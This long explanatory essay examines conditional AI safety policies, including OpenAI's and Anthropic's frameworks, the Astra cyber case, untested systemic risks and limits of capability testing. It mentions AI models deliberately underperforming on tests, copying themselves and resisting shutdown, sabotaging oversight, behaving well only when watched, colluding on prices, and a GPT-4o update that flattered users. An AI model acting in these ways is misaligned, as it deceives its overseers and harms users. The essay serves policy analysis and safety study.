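# Limits of AI safety policies that act only when a dangerous capability is detected

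## What is a conditional safety policy, and why do developers use one?

A conditional safety policy, also commonly called an if-then commitment, requires an AI developer to put stronger safeguards on a model once the model meets a stated condition, usually a test result. A safeguard can be any measure that limits harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering or monitoring its use, restricting access, or protecting the model against theft. Many companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have adopted a conditional safety policy in some form. They publish it in a frontier safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from those models.

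These policies address the most extreme risks from AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and Anthropic (2023) used nearly the same figures in its first policy. The usual concerns are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond what people can oversee. Developers cannot fully predict which of these abilities a new model will have. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which every new model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A manufacturer would need a way to check each car and a plan for what to do if it found a dangerous power.

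METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the first general case for conditional safety policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy, written with METR's advice, took effect the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by mid-2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such documents. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, reproduced the key text in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks. All twelve include safeguards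 for deployed models, nine include capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development.

### The four parts

A conditional policy must specify a threat, a capability threshold, a test, and the safeguards required once a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer illustrates all four with one example, a model that gives expert-level advice on making weapons.

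A person with the right expertise and a fairly modest budget could make some chemical and biological weapons, but few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it that way. A model that could answer questions and diagnose problems from photographs of the work as well as an expert would make that help available to anyone with access to the model.

The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the level of ability at which the policy calls for more safeguards. In his example, a model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field.

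Once a model has this ability, its developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

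The test in such a policy is a dangerous capability evaluation. Ideally, researchers would compare how well novices can make and release a real weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it by having novices do laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert take the model's place and advise novices over chat, then turn the transcripts into questions for automated tests. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, and most testing in 2024 was of this simple kind.

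Simple tests of this sort are deliberately easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that does badly on questions about biology is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, but doing well is much weaker evidence that it could. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed "limit evals" for when models pass the easy tests. These are the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. An easier test is then useful to the extent that failing it is strong evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval. If a model passes even the limit eval, Karnofsky argues, its developer should assume a strong possibility that the dangerous capability is present and act accordingly, since no harder practical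 test remains.

Testers also have to try to draw out a model's full abilities, which is called elicitation, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or more training. A policy can also include a safety buffer, which requires stronger safeguards when tests show that a model is getting near the threshold, before there is proof that it has reached it.

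### One model's path through OpenAI's framework

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lays out the procedure in unusual detail. It covers three areas of capability and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
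| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months on end |

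A High capability significantly increases an existing danger. OpenAI must have suitable security while it develops a model with such a capability, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A Critical capability creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In all three areas, the guideline for a Critical capability is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet that standard.

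OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to reach the Critical level. Like every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, it had to go through Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. To approximate what a capable attacker could extract, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world.

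The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group has three choices. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed a capability threshold and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for "deep dives", which are slower and more expensive studies such as attempts by human experts to draw out the capability, laboratory trials, or tests by outside organisations. In choosing, the group considers how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has, as well as the scores.

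On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, based on early results from automated tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for a final finding, it tightened security at once and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

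OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on this set, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

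The next step is a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to specific safeguards, and gives the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may act without the group, but the board of directors can reverse the decision. For Astra, OpenAI relied on stronger refusal training, monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. When OpenAI tested prompts meant to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September,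 less than four weeks after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI has since added to this procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It also describes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

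### The reasoning below the threshold

Before Astra and the models that came just before it, the procedure usually ended early, with a finding that the model had crossed no threshold. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it had been confident its models were safe to deploy because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in the areas it tracked. The reasoning is that a certain harm requires a certain ability, so a model that lacks the ability needs no special safeguard against that harm.

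The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability is very strong when its premises are true, and in one respect stronger than any argument from safeguards. Filters can miss things, users can trick a model out of its refusals, and thieves can steal weights, but none of that matters much if the model could not help with a weapon. However, the argument depends entirely on the claim that the model lacks the ability, and the main evidence for that claim is the capability test.

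Anthropic's original policy applied the same reasoning through a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 1 is for systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess, and it requires nothing. Level 2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic committed to pausing whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level.

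Level 2 included refusal training, rules on acceptable use, automated detection of harmful requests and security against opportunistic attackers. It left out the costly measures of level 3, such as defences to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights, and intensive testing by experts before release. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with biosafety is limited, because the highest biosafety levels cover organisms that exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. The company therefore left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

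### The case for conditional policies

Strong safeguards are burdensome, and a conditional policy limits the burden to models that may be dangerous. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Applying such safeguards to a model that cannot do the harm in question would not reduce the risk of that harm.

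Karnofsky argues that if a quick, cheap measure would remove a risk, developers have little need for a condition and can apply the measure as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. Conditions are for safeguards that are expensive or take a long time to prepare. He would reserve them for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

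A conditional policy also lets people act together without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. People who expect models to give expert weapons advice next year can support the policy because it will soon require strong safeguards, while those who think models will never do so can support it because they expect it to require little more than testing. METR made this a main argument for such policies in 2023, addressing both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought worry was premature, but added that this works only if the evaluations are accurate enough. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from October 2023, addressed those who wanted a halt. It argued that calls for a general pause were nebulous, whereas a rule that lets developers scale up only when evaluations permit it was a concrete proposal that the public could support.

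A conditional policy also helps a company prepare. Good security and reliable refusals take years to build, so a company that waits for a dangerous model before starting will be late. If it has stated a threshold and expects the capability in two years, it knows which teams to staff now. Some of that work is useful even if the forecast is wrong, because protecting a model's weights helps against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

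There is some evidence for this last argument. When Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, it reported that having to meet its own level 3 standard had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content (Anthropic, 2026). It put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. It also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, and its account cannot show what it would have built without one. Still, it had outlined the safeguards about twenty months before it put them into effect.

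METR also hoped that if several developers tried out thresholds and tests on themselves, regulators would later have working methods to start from and experienced people to hire. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks, and did not offer the policies as a substitute for regulation. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky described work on these policies as experimenting and prototyping. He thought the framework suits dangers that arrive as a few large catastrophes, where prevention is possible and worthwhile. Harm that builds up through many small incidents, in his view, may be better handled by noticing it and responding.

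## Which risks are never tested for?

A developer that follows a conditional policy tests its models for the dangers on the policy's list. A danger that is not on the list has no threshold, so no test result can trigger stronger safeguards against it. Better tests do not close this gap, because it comes from the developer's choice of which dangers to list.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls the dangers on its list Tracked Categories. Under its published rules, a capability is included only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. The nuclear example is OpenAI's, and the others are illustrations.

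| Criterion | What it requires | A harm it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | A danger that nobody has thought of yet |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Help with nuclear weapons, which nobody can fully study without classified information |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Help with derailing a train, which might kill 300 people |
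| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of 2021 | Propaganda from a government that already had the staff and money to produce just as much |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right | A slow decline in students' writing that schools could still reverse |

OpenAI deliberately set a high severity threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it notes that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. But an attack that killed 300 people would fall well short of the threshold, even though it would be among the deadliest terrorist attacks of recent decades.

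A harm can count as net new under OpenAI's definition even if some people could already cause it. Governments built biological weapons long before capable AI models existed, but novices could not, so a model that enables novices to build them creates a new risk.

Whether a risk can be measured has more influence on whether it makes the list. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the Tracked Categories. It explained that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The need for material and equipment suggests that the risk is smaller, but classification suggests only that a company cannot test for it. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons and checks how well they do so.

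OpenAI now treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a Research Category, one of five areas that it studies but does not consider ready for full tracking. It sets no High or Critical threshold for any of the five. The other four concern what a model might do on its own, such as deliberately underperforming in tests or copying itself and resisting shutdown. OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen in each area, develop better tests and publish summaries where it can. It also lists "potential" responses, which for nuclear risk means stronger safeguards in consultation with the US government.

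Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows the same preference for what can be measured. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It argues that this field suits current models best and that automating it could speed up all the other threats, but it also says that AI research is easier to assess than the other fields. If a model transformed weapons development first, it would meet Anthropic's description of the threshold, but Anthropic would have no test designed to detect this.

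OpenAI's last criterion keeps a slow harm off the list as long as somebody could still remedy it. Applying it requires a forecast, because whether anyone will remedy the harm depends on people noticing it, agreeing on its cause and giving up whatever benefits came with it. A harm could be judged remediable year after year and stay off the list until it is too late to remedy.

Some models also go untested, because OpenAI's framework covers only releases that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. If a model is below the High level, fine-tuned versions of it (those trained further for a particular purpose) ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety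 tests of fine-tuned models, though Fortune (2025) reported that he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

### How the lists have changed

Persuasion was one of the risk categories in the first version of OpenAI's framework, which allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or lower in every category once safeguards were in place. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium on persuasion when the company stopped evaluating it specifically in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A higher score could therefore have blocked a release.

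OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion did not fit its new criteria and because many of the problems persuasion causes need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

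By contrast, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

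Harmful manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's published policies in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But it sets capability tiers only for other risks, such as cyberattacks, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. The company argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because such an operation depends on accounts, audiences and repeated posting, which a tester can't see in the model alone. Still, it means a company can list a risk without having any test for it that could hold up a release.

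In February 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its list, along with all references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in the earlier policy, only a capability under "active assessment". The revision also added a category, high-stakes sabotage, for models that could interfere with how people train their successors or judge their safety.

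As a result, two leading developers now treat cyberattack capability very differently. It is one of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, and the one in which Astra reached the Critical level. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. That policy's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

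OpenAI's list may change again. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assesses the same three categories.

### Risks nobody has described

A company cannot set a threshold for a danger no one has thought of, but it can commit to looking for such dangers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that few companies have done so. Their organisation, SaferAI, checked the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published its reasoning and supporting quotations for each judgement.

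Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories fixed in advance and describe no process for noticing new ones. Such a process could include open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model's capabilities without a set list of dangers to check.

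The scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company might search for unknown risks without having committed to it, or commit to it and not follow through. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They took their criteria from earlier work led by one of their own co-authors, Siméon Campos. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. These limitations weaken the overall ranking more than they weaken the finding on unknown risks, because it is fairly easy to check whether a document describes a way of looking for such risks.

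OpenAI periodically reviews its risk categories and can add new ones, drawing on its own research, outside experts and the US government. It can add a danger once somebody has described it, but only if the danger meets OpenAI's five criteria, starting with a causal path to severe harm.

### Harm that builds up from many small effects

OpenAI's capability thresholds describe things an AI system could help someone do or could do on its own, but some harms do not come from a single action by a single system.

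The lawsuits over chatbots and minors are an example. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. Other families have brought similar cases. These are allegations, and it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in any one death.

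Small effects matter when a model has many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to over a million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress whether or not they used ChatGPT. But a change in the model's behaviour that affected only one in a thousand of them would still affect more than a thousand people every week, and no single event would draw attention to it.

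A capability threshold is a poor tool for this kind of harm because less advanced models can also hold a warm, absorbing conversation. Character.AI was not selling the most capable models of its day. The risk depends on how a model tends to respond to vulnerable users, which researchers call its propensity, and on product features such as age checks and limits on long sessions.

Developers run some tests of this sort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes test results for responses to users under 18 and for simulated mental health conversations. These results appear in separate chapters from the Preparedness assessment, and the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for them. If a model did badly, OpenAI could choose to delay its release, but its conditional policy would not require a delay.

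The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, discusses companion apps in a chapter on risks to human autonomy. It classifies both these risks and the effects of AI on jobs as systemic. Neither kind of risk is among OpenAI's Tracked Categories or Anthropic's thresholds.

### Slow loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a much larger version of the problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control over their future without any AI system seizing power, and even without any dramatic failure.

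The argument starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each of these roles, organisations that don't use it fall behind their competitors, which pushes them to adopt it. Each replacement makes an organisation less dependent on people, so it has less reason to serve them.

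A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has a strong interest in a healthy, educated and reasonably content workforce. If most of its revenue came instead from companies run largely by AI, and AI systems did much of its administration and policing, it could neglect its citizens with far less harm to itself. Some states that depend on oil revenue already show a mild form of this. The changes would also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them, and those laws would speed up the replacement of workers.

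A serious objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could tax AI profits or use AI advisers to defend their interests. Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who do not work, such as pensioners, which suggests that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that rights and property depend on institutions that the same pressures would change. Pensioners live in countries that still rely on human workers and soldiers, so their position is weak evidence about a country that relies on neither. The argument rests mostly on history and reasoning about incentives, and nobody knows how strong these effects would be.

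Even if the argument is right, a dangerous capability evaluation would be very unlikely to detect the process. Every model involved could be obedient, honest and useless for making weapons. The signs would appear in society, for example in the share of income going to human workers or the share of important decisions people still make. The loss could well become irremediable, as OpenAI's fifth criterion requires, but no test of a model would closely track it.

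Present policies cover a fast version of this danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research and OpenAI's for self-improvement both concern AI progress that outruns human oversight. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve individual agency and humanity's control over its future. But OpenAI has not made the slow loss of that control a Tracked Category.

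### Harm from many systems at once

Systems that are harmless alone can also do damage together. The clearest case so far involved simple trading programs on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two US financial regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment firm used an automated program that day to sell 75,000 stock index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. Major US share indexes, already down on the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. The futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

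Each program did more or less what its owner had designed it to do, and testing any one of them alone would not have revealed the crash. Modern AI models can also produce unwanted results when they interact. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. High prices are far from a catastrophe, but the experiment shows that a group of agents can behave in ways nobody would expect from their instructions.

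The Astra system card also includes tests for unintended communication between agents, including whether the model engages with messages from outside agents. OpenAI reports these tests under alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as intended. They are useful, but they examine how one company's model behaves. The result of an interaction also depends on how many other systems are involved, who built them and what rules they operate under. A developer can simulate some of this, but it cannot test its model against every system that other companies will release.

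### Do other policies cover the rest?

Developers reasonably reply that conditional policies are for catastrophes and that other policies deal with everything else. Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns, and that it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. A policy that covered every possible harm would leave testers less time for each one, and it might apply the same procedure to rude answers and biological weapons.

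Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview supports the reply. In 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The system card states that this decision did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had removed cyber operations from that policy but still held back a model with dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic also restricted access to the later Mythos 5 and offered the public a version called Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity.

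This shows that a developer can be cautious without a threshold. But Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos, and outsiders had no published condition for judging whether the restriction came soon enough or when it could safely end. A company under more commercial pressure could have released the same model to everyone without breaking a policy like Anthropic's.

An episode at OpenAI is less favourable to the reply. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the new Preparedness Framework, the company released a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The updated model encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that its Model Spec already discouraged such behaviour, and that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off. But its pre-release checks included no specific test for flattery, and trials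 with a small number of users had gone well. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Another policy, the Model Spec, covered this harm, but the problem still reached users because nobody had turned that policy into a test. The quick withdrawal also supports Karnofsky's view that developers can handle many smaller harms by noticing them and responding.

The reply is weakest for harms that would be catastrophic but that no test of a single model can detect. A usage policy restricts what people may do with a model, but nobody breaks it by replacing staff with AI or by running an honest trading agent in a market full of similar agents. These dangers are too large to leave to usage policies, yet they don't meet OpenAI's criteria because no evaluation tracks them closely. The legal rules narrow the gap only a little. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a threshold of more than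 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but it applies to a single incident. Deaths that occur one at a time over several years would not meet it, however many there were.

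## How much does it show when a test finds no danger?

A developer can also miss a danger that it does test for. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that leaves out strong safeguards because it judges its model too weak to need them is treating that score as an upper bound.

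### Why failing a test proves less than passing it

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current testing methods cannot provide an upper bound on a model's capabilities, mainly because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. Models also learn from the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might manage the whole task after seeing a few examples.

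For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think testing could in principle be good enough. Testers need to know only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it can do. They may also have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further. They lose those advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, so how reassuring a test result is depends partly on good security.

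How much a negative result shows also depends on who the attacker is. Testers can probably outdo an amateur, but a government has far more money and expertise, and its specialists' abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart note that a government has little reason to spend heavily on a model that is no better than its own experts. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2024, because Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity.

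The comparison with attackers does not help when the danger is a model acting on its own. A misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with those of its developers, might use abilities that no human tester had found. Testers would also need to know the model's propensities, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no method, even in theory, for measuring those reliably. If a model misbehaves in a test where it appears to be unobserved, testers learn something important, but they learn much less if it behaves well.

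A test that finds no danger can still be convincing if the model falls far short of the dangerous level despite a serious attempt to bring out its abilities. For example, nobody seriously worries that better prompting could turn GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to keep a story consistent for a page, into an expert weapons adviser. How far short a model must fall depends on how much its score could rise with better elicitation.

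### How much elicitation can change a score

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. Buffer overflows are flaws that let a program write more data than its allotted memory can hold. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model tools like those a human researcher would use, including a debugger and a way to run scripts. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the model then exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had relied on the 5% result would have badly misjudged the model, although the benchmark's programs were small test cases and even a perfect score did not mean that it could break into real systems.

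Testers now routinely give models tools, but they usually limit computing power by capping the number of tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) a model may process in each attempt, which keeps costs down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised this limit to 50 million tokens for a study with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled. AISI warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold.

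An attacker could easily afford an attempt at the 50 million limit. The average attempt cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Testing costs much more in total because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

Low token limits also hide the most worrying abilities first, because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results as a time horizon, here the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is partly an extrapolation, since AISI has put the longest task in the set at 12 hours. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly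 20 hours.

More computing helps more in some areas than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, comparing scores at the token limits testers usually set with scores at higher limits.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
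|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

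The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already allow a lot of computing there. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving early even though the usual limit is low. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. The averages also hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

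Letting models submit more than one answer improved results on all five benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. A hacker usually sees quickly whether a break-in has worked, while someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait days or weeks for an unclear result. A test that allows one attempt without feedback therefore probably understates the danger more in cybersecurity than in biology.

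McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally scored higher at large limits, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. If testers use the same limit for each generation, they may underestimate the new models by more than they did the old ones.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about what a model can do, without a description of how it was tested, is only a claim about one test set-up. Microsoft accepts this in principle, and in its frontier safety framework it tells testers to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the attackers it is concerned about. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 75% on this criterion, but noted that the framework does not state what resources it assumes attackers have or how much computing goes into fine-tuning.

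### The gap between the test and the harm

Even with perfect elicitation, a test might measure the wrong thing, because testers have to use a proxy, a safer task that they hope needs the same abilities as the real harm. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but a real attacker doesn't choose problems from that set.

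*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) shows how testers can work from a threat to a suitable task. In its example, a software developer employed at a power plant or similar site wants to attack it but has no security training. The developer can already program and has access to the network, so it would be a waste to test whether a model helps with either. The test should instead cover the skill the developer lacks, which is moving from one computer to others on the network without setting off the security software. A test of whether the model can break in from outside would be irrelevant to this threat, however difficult it was.

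Gekker and colleagues describe a subtler problem with testing whether a model can discover new software flaws. If testers give the model a program with a known flaw, it may remember the solution from its training data or look it up online. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup, but real attackers have the internet, so the test no longer matches the threat.

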